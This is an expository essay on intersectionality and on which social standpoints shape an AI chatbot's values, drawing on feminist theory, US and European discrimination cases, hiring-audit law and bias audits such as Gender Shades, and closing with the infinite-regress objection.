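# Intersectionality and the Multiplication of Standpoints in Specifying AI Values

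## What standpoints are, and how an AI system's values are specified

A company that builds a chatbot usually decides which replies count as unsafe by asking people. It may pay annotators to judge sample replies, have its staff write down principles, or invite the public to comment. The company then uses the answers to guide the system's training, so these people's judgments become the working definition of "unsafe". In 2022, OpenAI researchers wrote that one of their training methods followed the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers" (quoted in Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*).

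Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that her husband beats her, and it advises her to call the police. Many annotators would mark that reply as safe and helpful. But if she is an undocumented immigrant, the call may lead to her deportation, and an annotator who has worked with women in her situation might mark the same reply as unsafe. A company could balance its annotators separately by sex and by immigration status and still have none who know about this risk.

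Intersectionality is the view that systems such as racism and sexism shape one another, so studying each alone does not reveal their combined effects. People affected by different combinations of these systems see and suffer different things. If an AI system's values should reflect more than one social standpoint, a developer then has to ask how many standpoints there are and how anyone could choose among or combine them.

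### Intersectionality and the matrix of domination

In the nineteenth century, Black feminists in the United States were already writing about how race and sex work together. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) named this idea intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. She criticized what she called the single-axis framework, which examines discrimination one category at a time. She argued that in race cases, courts tended to picture Black people who were otherwise privileged by sex or class, and in sex cases, white women of some means. This left out Black women, as when a court refused to let five of them sue General Motors specifically as Black women. Crenshaw called their experience "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and concluded that adding Black women to an existing analysis would not fix that analysis.

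Two years later Crenshaw (1991), in *Mapping the Margins*, applied the idea to violence against women, drawing on visits to shelters in minority communities in Los Angeles. Many women there were poor and had children to care for. Discrimination in hiring and housing made it harder for women of color to leave, and high unemployment in their communities meant that friends and relatives were less able to take them in. A shelter that dealt only with the violence would have missed much of what kept them in danger. Crenshaw described intersectionality as a provisional concept and denied that it was a "totalizing theory of identity". She concentrated on race and gender but expected others to bring in class, sexual orientation, age and color. She set no limit to the list, which is one source of the later complaint that intersectional reasoning gives no principled place to stop dividing groups.

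In *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins approached the same subject through social structure, treating race, class and gender as axes of one overarching system. She called the overall organization of intersecting oppressions in a society a "matrix of domination." Most people in such a matrix have both advantages and disadvantages. A white woman, for instance, is disadvantaged by her gender but advantaged by her race.

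In a chapter of the 1990 edition of *Black Feminist Thought*, Collins described three levels at which people experience domination: personal biography, the culture of a community, and institutions. Her better-known scheme of four "domains of power" comes from the book's second edition, published in 2000. She wrote that the structural domain organizes oppression, the disciplinary domain manages it, the hegemonic domain justifies it, and the interpersonal domain shapes everyday experience.

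*The Difference That Power Makes* (Collins, 2017) illustrates each of the four domains of power with efforts to suppress Black and Latino votes in the 2016 US presidential election. Legal action to have voters declared ineligible belongs to the structural domain, and moving a polling place for low-income Black voters into the sheriff's office belongs to the disciplinary domain. False stories about widespread voter fraud, which made some citizens look unworthy of the vote, belong to the hegemonic domain. By 2017 Collins called this domain "cultural" because she had decided that her earlier account left too little room for resistance. Encouraging white citizens to patrol the polls belongs to the interpersonal domain.

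The scheme is a sorting device, and Collins does not claim that one domain causes what happens in another. She also insists that each country has its own matrix. The United States and Brazil both have a history of slavery, yet racism, capitalism and sexism combine differently in each. Social categories that a developer draws up in California may not pick out the right groups in São Paulo.

### Adding disadvantages up

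On an additive account, being Black brings one set of disadvantages, being a woman brings another, and Black women face both sets added together. On an interactive account, the size or kind of one disadvantage depends on the other. In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, the philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva grant that the additive account sometimes fits, very roughly. In one study, low-income women of color were more affected by stereotype threat (the pressure of a negative stereotype about one's group) than people who belonged to only one or two of the disadvantaged groups.

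American wages also look additive at first glance, since white men earn the most and Black and Hispanic women the least. Gasdaglis and Madva reproduce a table of earnings from 1970 to 2013 that can be used to check this. The figures below are percentages of white men's earnings. The fourth column, calculated from their figures, is 100 minus both the gap for Black men and the gap for white women.

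| Year | Black men | White women | Black women, if the gaps added up | Black women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 | 48.2 |
| 1975 | 74.3 | 57.5 | 31.8 | 55.4 |
| 1990 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 42.5 | 62.5 |
| 2000 | 78.2 | 72.2 | 50.4 | 64.6 |
| 2013 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 53.1 | 64.0 |

The additive prediction is wrong every time, by 20 points in 1970 and by 11 in 2013. The gender gap in 2013 was 22 points among white workers and about 11 among Black workers, so there is no single wage penalty for being a woman to add. Treating the penalties as proportions and multiplying them gets closer, but it predicts 58.6 for Black women (75.1 percent of 78), still well short of the actual 64. Multiplication is much closer for Hispanic women in 2013, predicting 52.4 against an actual 54, so the size of the error in these simple methods depends on the group.

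Black women earned less than Black men and less than white women, but their combined shortfall was smaller than the sum of the two separate ones, which Crenshaw's phrase might not lead one to expect. Gasdaglis and Madva describe the same pattern in terms of white men's advantages. White men gain more from being men than men of color do, and more from being white than white women do. They suggest this is partly because well-off white married mothers work outside the home less than nonwhite married women. The table doesn't adjust for occupation or region, so it can't show what caused the pattern.

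In an experiment that Gasdaglis and Madva describe, participants recommended a starting salary for a man applying to manage a shop. His application suggested that he was white or Black, and straight or gay. Participants recommended more for the straight white man than for the straight Black man or the gay white man, but no more than for the gay Black man. Adding a fixed penalty for being Black to a fixed penalty for being gay can't produce that result. However, the finding comes from one imagined hiring decision and may not generalize.

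Some disadvantages differ in kind rather than amount. Gasdaglis and Madva cite Crenshaw's account of undocumented women who did not report abuse because they feared deportation, and of shelters that required English for talk therapy. The chatbot's advice goes wrong for the same reason. Citizen women may know the danger of staying with a violent husband, and undocumented men may know the danger of calling the police, but an average of their answers could easily leave out what it is like to face both at once.

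### Position, identity and standpoint

In feminist theory, having a standpoint usually requires more than being in a situation like the undocumented woman's. *Intersectionality, Intersectional Standpoints, and Identity Politics* (Meghani 2024) uses "standpoint" to mean a critical understanding that a group works out together from its social position. The term covers both a method for questioning the dominant account of society and the analyses that the method produces. A standpoint differs from a social position, which is where someone stands in relations of power, whether or not they have ever thought about it. It also differs from an identity, which is who someone is or takes themselves to be.

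The idea of a standpoint goes back to Marx's treatment of the working class. Later feminists, including the theorist Nancy Hartsock, stressed that people have to achieve a standpoint and are not born with one. Oppressed people are well placed to develop one and have more reason to try, but it still takes effort.

Meghani's example is the denial of public assistance to undocumented immigrants in the United States. Being poor, undocumented and ineligible for food stamps is a position, while the standpoint is the answer to people who defend the exclusion. One defense is that new arrivals have no real ties to the country. Meghani replies that the United States itself brought in Mexican farm workers under the Bracero Program between 1942 and 1964, that farms still needed them after it ended, and that some later migrants therefore already had family in the country when they arrived. From 1935 to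 1971, federal law also did not bar unauthorized immigrants from the main benefit programs. Many undocumented people will not know this history, and assembling it takes research as well as experience.

Crossing categories does not produce a standpoint either. Meghani takes the example of eugenics from Collins. The Nazi state sorted people by race, nationality, sexuality and disability together to decide whom to persecute, which was a kind of intersectional analysis used for domination. In a far more benign case, a developer that breaks down its safety ratings by race, gender and age has carried out an intersectional analysis without consulting any group's standpoint.

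Collins ties the word "standpoint" much more closely to position than Meghani does, listing among the common principles of intersectionality that people in different locations "have distinctive standpoints". Meghani's stricter definition also has a drawback, because it reserves the term for analyses that challenge the dominant order. By this definition, undocumented workers who reasoned together and decided that the exclusion was fair would not have reached a standpoint. A company that consulted only standpoints in Meghani's sense would therefore decide part of the political argument before consulting anyone.

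On either usage, counting combinations of categories is a poor way to count standpoints, and on the stricter one it fails completely. Two genders, five racial groups and four age bands make forty intersectional groups, meaning sets of people who share a combination of labels. One such group may have no standpoint because its members have never worked anything out together. Another may have several, since Meghani points out that different groups of undocumented people develop different analyses. A single standpoint may also span many of the forty groups, as one built by undocumented workers of both sexes and all ages would. There could therefore be fewer or more than forty standpoints.

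### Three routes into a chatbot

Value specification is any process that fixes what an AI system should treat as good or acceptable behavior. The best-known route runs through annotators' comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two possible replies and picks the better one, following the developer's instructions. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a numerical score. Further training then pushes the chatbot toward replies that score well. In the common version, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*:

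P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose reply A tells the woman to call the police, while reply B also warns her about immigration enforcement and suggests a shelter. If 90 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The other ten annotators' votes only narrow the gap, and would narrow it just as much if those annotators had clicked carelessly. The data don't record what they know about deportation. A reward model takes the prompt into account, so it could learn to favor B when a user mentions her immigration status, but only if enough annotators saw such prompts and knew to prefer B. The developer therefore chooses among standpoints when it recruits annotators, writes their instructions, and fits a single set of scores to all their votes. Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model but, as Smart and colleagues note,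 they still learn from preference data.

Developers also write principles down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behavior of its chatbot Claude, and states that it directly shapes that behavior. Anthropic uses it in training to produce synthetic data and to rank replies, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behavior.

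Here, whoever drafts and interprets the text chooses the standpoint. The constitution lists five people and "several Claude models" as authors, alongside many other contributors, and acknowledges external reviewers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced an update to the Spec that clarified, among other things, what counts as an appropriate relational interaction with a teenager. Parents, teenagers and clinicians could easily disagree about that, and so could parents in different communities. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, but a model could pass all of them while following one group's idea of what is appropriate.

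Written principles have one advantage over comparisons because they can include reasons, and a standpoint consists largely of reasons. A drafter could write that advice to contact the police may endanger someone without legal status, and explain why, whereas an annotator can only choose between responses. Whether such a sentence is included depends on who helps write the principles or who reads the draft.

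The remaining route is public consultation, in which a developer asks outsiders to propose principles or comment on existing ones. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a living document that changes as the company collects feedback from the community. Consultation can include people whom developers would not reach by hiring annotators. But the developer still decides whom to invite, what to ask and which answers to adopt, and a participant from an affected group may not bring the analysis that the group has developed.

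### What alignment researchers take human values to be

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on human values or intentions, mostly leaves these choices unstated. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with values. Two of the reviewers assessed each paper using thirteen questions. They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91 percent did not name a particular group whose values the system should follow.

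Some of these findings are more reliable than others. The reviewers put their overall agreement at around 85 percent, but the fifteen agreement rates they list average about 70 percent. They agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences and 75 percent on whether it defined values. They agreed only 51 percent of the time on whether a paper saw values as fixed or changing, so their finding that 53 percent of papers treat values as static deserves little weight. The sample also leans toward papers that discuss preferences, since all four starting papers belong to the tradition of learning from human feedback and papers that cite them are likely to share that focus. The review is good evidence about that tradition up to 2024, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

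The assumption about preferences matters most for standpoints. These papers record a preference as one person's choice between two replies, whereas a standpoint belongs to a group and comes with an argument. The argument might not matter if enough people who hold the standpoint rated replies accordingly. But only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people did the rating, and those that did usually had fewer than 100. A pool of that size, divided evenly among forty intersectional groups, would have two or three people in each. Some of the papers used language models or simulated people instead of human raters.

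## Law and AI audits that test one category at a time

American judges faced the problem of multiplying groups decades before AI developers did. In 1976 a federal judge in St. Louis had to decide whether Black women could sue an employer as Black women, and he worried about how many other groups might then sue.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion on appeal in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), General Motors employed one Black woman at its St. Louis plant before 1970, as a janitor. Missouri law limited women's working day, so until May 1970 the company kept women off the assembly line unless it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. Some women made car seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", but none of them was Black. The company then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970,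 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut the plant's workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Its agreement with the union required it to lay off the newest workers first, and people hired after May 24, 1968, lost their jobs. The only Black woman who kept her job was the janitor. The seniority rule mentioned neither race nor sex, but Black women whom the company had earlier refused to hire lacked the seniority to keep their jobs. Emma DeGraffenreid first applied in 1968. The company hired her in June 1973, after she applied again, and laid her off seven months later. She said that without the company's discrimination she would have applied in 1965, and a worker hired then would have kept her job.

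DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued General Motors and the union under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, first found that the case raised questions he could not settle without a trial. In May 1976 he reconsidered on his own initiative and ruled against the women in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976).

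On sex, the judge reasoned that General Motors had employed women for years before the Act, so its seniority system could not be carrying forward discrimination against women, but the women it had employed were white. He also accepted the company's reliance on Missouri's restrictions. On race, he thought the plaintiffs had a viable claim but wanted to join it to another suit against General Motors, *Mosley*. They objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. When the judge in *Mosley* refused to combine the cases, the race claim was dismissed too, though the plaintiffs could file it again. As Crenshaw points out, *Mosley* did not address the seniority system.

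That left their claim as Black women. The judge saw no sign that Congress had meant to give Black women greater standing than other groups, such as Black men, and thought that combining the two grounds would create a "super-remedy" beyond what the law's drafters intended. He also feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The worry about a super-remedy is weak, because the women wanted seniority to make up for the years of exclusion, which is an ordinary remedy in a discrimination case. The worry about permutations is more serious and has persisted since the case.

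Crenshaw also noticed that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" typically rely on a combination of race and sex. If their employer treats white women and Black men well, it isn't discriminating against white people or men in general. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim for combining the two. If the number of possible combinations is a reason to reject Black women's claims, it is equally a reason to reject white men's.

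Courts have also made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman wanted to represent all the women at her company, and the court refused because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She could then rely only on statistics about Black women. The court would not treat the shortage of Black women supervisors as evidence because promoting two Black women would have brought the company up to the expected share. In *Payne v. Travenol*, Black women proved extensive race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the court would not extend the remedy to Black men because it thought the two groups' interests might conflict.

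Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars may hit a person from one direction or several at once. On her account, Black women may need to sue as women, as Black people or as Black women, depending on what happened. An audit that reported only combined groups would repeat the mistake in *Moore* by splitting the evidence of a pattern that affects all women into groups too small to prove it.

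The Eighth Circuit did not adopt the lower court's concern about permutations. It wrote that it did "not subscribe entirely" to that court's reasoning, upheld part of the ruling on other grounds and sent part of the case back. After the parties submitted the appeal, the Supreme Court held in *Teamsters v. United States* that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems even when they perpetuate discrimination from before the Act. That holding was an obstacle to any Title VII challenge to the layoffs, whether the women sued on one ground or two. *Lam's Legacy*, a note in the California Law Review, describes the Eighth Circuit as affirming that Black women are not a protected class, but the court decided the appeal on the seniority issue.

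### Whether the law can stop at two traits

Three years later another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, accepted the combined claim in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied for several promotions at a nonprofit in Texas, and every post had gone to a man or to a woman who was not Black. The trial court had found no race discrimination because the man who got the last post was Black, and no sex discrimination partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory jobs. The Fifth Circuit held that neither fact defeated Jefferies's claim, since an employer can treat Black men and white women fairly and still discriminate against Black women.

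The court relied partly on the wording of Title VII, which forbids discrimination because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". It read the "or" to mean that the law covers discrimination based on "any or all of the listed characteristics". It also relied on earlier "sex-plus" cases, in which an employer had disadvantaged only some women. In one, a company refused to hire women with preschool children but hired men who had them. The court thought it absurd for the law to protect mothers of small children as a subgroup but not Black women.

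Judge Randall, who wrote the court's opinion, recorded her doubts in a footnote. Title VII protects race but not having young children, so the sex-plus cases had never settled how a court should treat evidence about Black men and white women when a claim rests on both race and sex. She wanted the trial court to address the problems of proof before the appeals court announced a rule. Though she objected mainly to the timing, she identified what the decision changed. A court could now compare Jefferies with Black men and white women as outsiders to her group, whereas the trial court had treated them as members of it.

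In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia tried to limit *Jefferies*. Rosabelle Judge, a Black woman who worked on equal employment for the US Army in Germany, complained that it had passed her over for promotions that went to Black men and white women. The court warned that a protected subgroup for every combination of traits would turn discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra", so it confined combined claims to one protected trait plus one other. Her claim fell within that limit, but she lost on the evidence.

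As a stopping rule, the two-trait limit is easy to apply but much harder to justify. Title VII lists five traits, which can form ten pairs and sixteen larger combinations, and the rule allows the pairs but not the larger combinations. But the number of groups also depends on how finely each trait divides people. The rule allows the 1,000 groups formed by 100 national origins and ten religions, yet forbids the 100 formed by two sexes, five races and ten religions. *Jefferies* doesn't support stopping at two either, since its reading of "or" extended to "all" the listed traits. Jefferies's complaint said she was a woman, Black and "up in age", though the age claim never became a real issue at trial.

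Two traits are also too few to describe some complaints. *Cross Statute Employment Discrimination Claims and the Need for a Super Statute* (2022) imagines an employer who regards a worker as a "crazy, old Russian". The insult combines disability, age and national origin, which fall under three separate federal laws. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, also combines claims under separate laws. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal court let the age claim go forward as a collective action for older applicants. Evidence that the software disfavors older applicants would not show how it treats older Black applicants with a disability.

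Even a claim that combines only two traits can fail when different statutes cover them. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a fired bank teller's claim of discrimination based on age plus sex. OnLabor's *Intersectional Age Claims After Bostock* (2021) explains that the court declined to apply the Supreme Court's more generous 2020 reading of Title VII to the age discrimination law.

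The best argument for some limit is that combining more traits makes discrimination harder to prove, because fewer colleagues share them all and a pattern is harder to tell from chance. This matters in a disparate-impact case, where the plaintiff uses statistics to show that a neutral practice falls harder on one group. It matters much less in a disparate-treatment case, where the question is why an employer treated a particular person badly. The judge considers only the plaintiff's own combination of traits, not every combination someone might imagine.

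Maivan Clech Lam, the plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit case *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), was a woman of Vietnamese descent who had applied to direct a law school's program in Pacific and Asian law. She was one of ten finalists until a hostile professor took over the hiring committee, which then discussed sending the faculty only one name, a white man's. The faculty later cancelled the search. The trial court ruled against Lam partly because the school had looked favorably on an Asian man and a white woman. The Ninth Circuit ordered a trial over the cancelled search but upheld the ruling for the school on a second one. In a passage that *Lam's Legacy* quotes, it criticized the lower court for treating racism and sexism as "amenable to almost mathematical treatment". Lam relied on testimony about what her colleagues had said and done, so she did not need statistics on a large number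 of Asian women.

*Lam's Legacy* reports that lower courts in the Ninth Circuit often ignore *Lam* and that the Supreme Court has never ruled squarely on combined claims under Title VII. It also cites figures showing that workers who allege intersectional discrimination lose 96 percent of their cases, compared with 73 percent for those who allege a single ground. Some of that gap may reflect how courts treat combined claims. But plaintiffs with little evidence may also list every available ground, which would produce a gap even if judges were fair.

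### How a hiring process can pass both tests

The best-known statistical test in American employment law is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines published in 1978. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The test is a rule of thumb, and an employer can still defend a practice that fails it by showing that the job requires the practice.

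Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply to a company.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Ratio to highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 40 | 0.80 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 0.60 |

The company selects 90 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, or 45 and 40 percent. Dividing 40 by 45 gives 0.89, so it passes on sex. It also selects 90 of 200 white applicants and 80 of 200 Black applicants, so it passes on race with the same ratio. Only comparing applicants by sex and race together shows that the company selects Black women at 0.60 times the rate for Black men or white women. The high rates for those two groups hide the low rate for Black women, just as the Black man's promotion and the women supervisors did in *Jefferies*.

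The same thing can happen with three traits. Imagine 100 applicants in each of the eight groups formed by race, sex and religion. An employer hires 40 each of Black Muslim women, Black Christian men, white Christian women and white Muslim men, and 60 from each of the other four groups. The hiring rate is then exactly 50 percent for every race, sex and religion, and for every combination of two traits, but Black Muslim women are hired at two-thirds the rate of Black Christian women. Such an exact pattern is unlikely in practice, but it shows that an auditor who checks every pair of traits can still miss disparities between groups defined by three. Computer scientists call this kind of concealment "fairness gerrymandering."

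### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru applied the combined test to commercial AI. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled each by gender and by lighter or darker skin. They ran the photographs through three companies' software for guessing gender from a face. The table gives the percentage of wrong guesses. As in the wage table, the fifth column shows the additive account's prediction.

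| Company | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women, if the gaps added up | Darker women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 34.5 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 18.8 | 34.7 |

For all three companies, darker-skinned women fared far worse than one would predict by adding the separate effects of skin color and gender. In the wage data, by contrast, adding the effects overstated the shortfall. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so testing for skin color differences only among men would have revealed no problem.

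A single-axis audit by gender would still have revealed a problem, since Face++ made mistakes on 21.3 percent of women and 0.7 percent of men. But it would not have shown that the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who had an error rate of nearly 35 percent, compared with 6 percent for lighter-skinned women. An engineer who responded by collecting more photographs of women in general could easily have added mostly lighter-skinned ones.

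In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested updated software from the three companies in the first audit and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests that the three companies reduced their errors because the first audit had publicly named them, although they might have been working on it anyway.

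Both audits were based on the assumption that guessing gender from a face was worth doing well. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove this feature from its face-analysis service. Equal error rates could not have settled whether to offer the feature, particularly for people whose gender does not match what strangers see.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires combined testing for some hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths rule. City regulations require ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two together, so an audit of a process like the one in the table above would reveal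 the disparity that its two scores of 0.89 don't show.

The regulations follow the federal government's reporting categories, which divide people into two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, making fourteen combinations. They leave out age and disability, so the law covers combinations of only two traits, sex and race or ethnicity. An audit could therefore show no disparity for a tool that rejected older women far more often than anyone else, or for one that rejected Derek Mobley for his age or disability.

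An auditor may also exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, provided that the summary reports the group's size and selection rate. Very small groups produce unreliable ratios, but a percentage is a strange way to identify them. The auditor could leave out a group of 99 people in a pool of 5,000 applicants but would have to include a group of four in a pool of 200, where a single extra hire would move the group's selection rate by 25 points.

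Local Law 144 sets no minimum score, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has met its duty under the law, although someone suing under another law might be able to use the number. The law therefore works mainly through publicity, but few employers have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply.

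In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants rarely know what software assessed them or how it treated other people.

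### Combined grounds in American, European and British law

In the United States, federal policy has moved away from statistical tests of discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. The order could not repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so workers could still bring these claims themselves, but without the agency's help they have to obtain the employer's data and pay for the analysis.

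By contrast, California's civil rights laws have expressly covered discrimination on any combination of protected characteristics, not just pairs, since January 2025. Regulations that took effect there in October 2025 apply the state's employment law to automated decisions and let courts consider whether an employer tested its software for bias. In Illinois, a law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. Neither state prescribes a table of combined groups, as New York City does.

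The EU's Court of Justice reached a conclusion similar to *DeGraffenreid* in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). A gay man challenged a pension rule that denied his partner a survivor's pension because the couple had not formed a civil partnership before he turned 60. Irish law did not yet allow them to form one at that time. The court found no discrimination on age or on sexual orientation taken alone, and held that combining them created no new category.

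The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive departs from that approach for pay. It defines intersectional discrimination as a combination of sex with any other protected "ground or grounds", and gave member states until June 2026 to write this into national law. But it does not require employers to collect data on any ground except sex. A Black woman can therefore bring a combined claim, but her employer may have no figures to help her prove it.

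The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires their developers to examine training data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. In limited circumstances, it lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so. It does not specify which combinations of characteristics they must check. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

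Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would allow claims of direct discrimination based on a combination of two protected characteristics, but not three. It leaves out indirect discrimination, the British equivalent of disparate impact, so it would not cover a hiring tool whose neutral scoring happened to disadvantage Black women. The government decided in 2011 not to bring the section into force, and in 2025 a later government was still gathering evidence on how to do so.

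### What an audit could show about a chatbot

All these tests depend on an outcome that everyone can identify, such as a job offer or a correct guess. Ranking job applicants with a language model also produces such an outcome. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) had three models match résumés to job descriptions while varying the names. The models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests, and in some comparisons they disadvantaged Black men's names every time. Black men fared worst here, whereas darker-skinned women fared worst in *Gender Shades*, so an auditor cannot assume which combination will do worst.

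A general chatbot mostly gives advice, explanations and companionship, so there is no selection rate to calculate. An auditor could still, for example, send the chatbot the same question many times, changing only what the user mentions about their race, sex or age, and compare how often it refuses, makes factual errors or gives shorter answers. That would catch a chatbot that explained a legal right fully to white men and vaguely to Black women. The method would also work for combined groups of any size, because the auditor can write as many questions as needed.

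But users sometimes need different treatment. If the chatbot tells both citizens and undocumented immigrants to call the police about a violent husband, an auditor who compares the replies will find nothing wrong.

The auditor could instead ask people to rate each reply as safe or unsafe and compare the ratings across groups. Suppose the chatbot advises 100 citizen women and 100 undocumented women to call the police. Raters who know nothing about deportation might rate 95 replies in each group as safe, for a ratio of 1.0. Raters who have worked with undocumented women might rate 95 replies to citizens as safe but only 30 replies to undocumented women, for a ratio of 0.32. The same advice would pass the four-fifths rule with the first set of raters and fail it with the second.

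## The infinite-regress objection and the replies to it

The infinite-regress objection to intersectionality is that the reasons for dividing a group may also apply to each smaller group, so the dividing could continue until every group has one member. Suppose a developer learns that telling undocumented women to call the police can put them in danger, and decides to consult undocumented women about its chatbot's rules. Some of them speak English and some don't. Some rely on a husband's income, and some would lose their family's support if they came out as lesbians. Any of these differences could change what counts as good advice, so if the developer was wrong to treat women as a single group, it may be just as wrong to treat undocumented women as one.

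### How the argument runs

The objection has five steps:

1. Nobody can understand a social category, such as women, apart from the other categories its members belong to, such as race and class.
2. A combination of categories, such as Black women, is also a social category, and its members differ in further ways.
3. So nobody can understand Black women apart from class, or poor Black women apart from age, and so on.
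4. The dividing ends only when each group contains one person.
5. So nobody can make true claims about social groups, only about individuals.

The first step could mean that every general claim about women is false, or only that such claims leave something out. Crenshaw's cases support the weaker reading, but the conclusion depends on the stronger one, because a claim can be incomplete and still true. For example, it is true that Face++ misjudged women more often than men in *Gender Shades*, even though its errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

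In *Gender Trouble* (1990), the philosopher Judith Butler raised an early version of the worry, arguing that any feminist "we" excludes some of the people it claims to represent. Butler also noticed that feminists who list color, sexuality, class and so on tend to finish with an embarrassed "etc.", because no list can capture a person completely. Butler thought this was partly good news, since an unstable category leaves room for new kinds of politics.

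The political theorist Iris Marion Young was more worried. In *Gender as Seriality* (1994), she described a dilemma: feminism needs some sense that women form a collective, but any attempt to say what women have in common seems to leave out some women whom feminists should include. She did not mention intersectionality by name, but she feared that if feminists gave up on groups, they would be left with liberal individualism, which treats each person as unique and so cannot describe oppression as systematic.

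In 2002 the legal scholar Nancy Ehrenreich applied the objection to political movements. *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory* (Kong 2022) quotes her definition of infinite regress as "the tendency of all identity groups to split into ever-smaller subgroups". Ehrenreich added a "zero sum" problem, in which a movement can't advance the interests of all its subgroups at once.

### Three complaints in one

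People who raise the objection may be complaining that there are too many groups, that nobody has a principled way to choose among them, or that members of a group can no longer make a claim together. These complaints need different answers.

The judge in *DeGraffenreid* was troubled by the number of possible groups. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine that General Motors had hired Muslims and people over 40, but no Muslims over 40. They then add a memo in which the chief executive asserts that older Muslims won't fit in, so the group no longer sounds contrived. They extend the list to Canadian-born, Black, Muslim, pregnant women over 40, whom an employer could also single out, though that is unlikely. A court can handle a huge number of possible groups because it waits for someone to sue, but a developer deciding whom to consult before anyone has complained can't wait in the same way.

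The complaint about choosing where to stop is harder to answer. Gasdaglis and Madva cite a study of American earnings that found no "pure" effect of race or of gender, and concluded that researchers must consider the two together. The same reasoning may also apply to sexual orientation. On average, gay men earn less than straight men, while lesbians earn more than straight women, so there may be no pure effect of race and gender together either. If researchers stop at race and gender only because those data are easy to get, they have not answered the objection.

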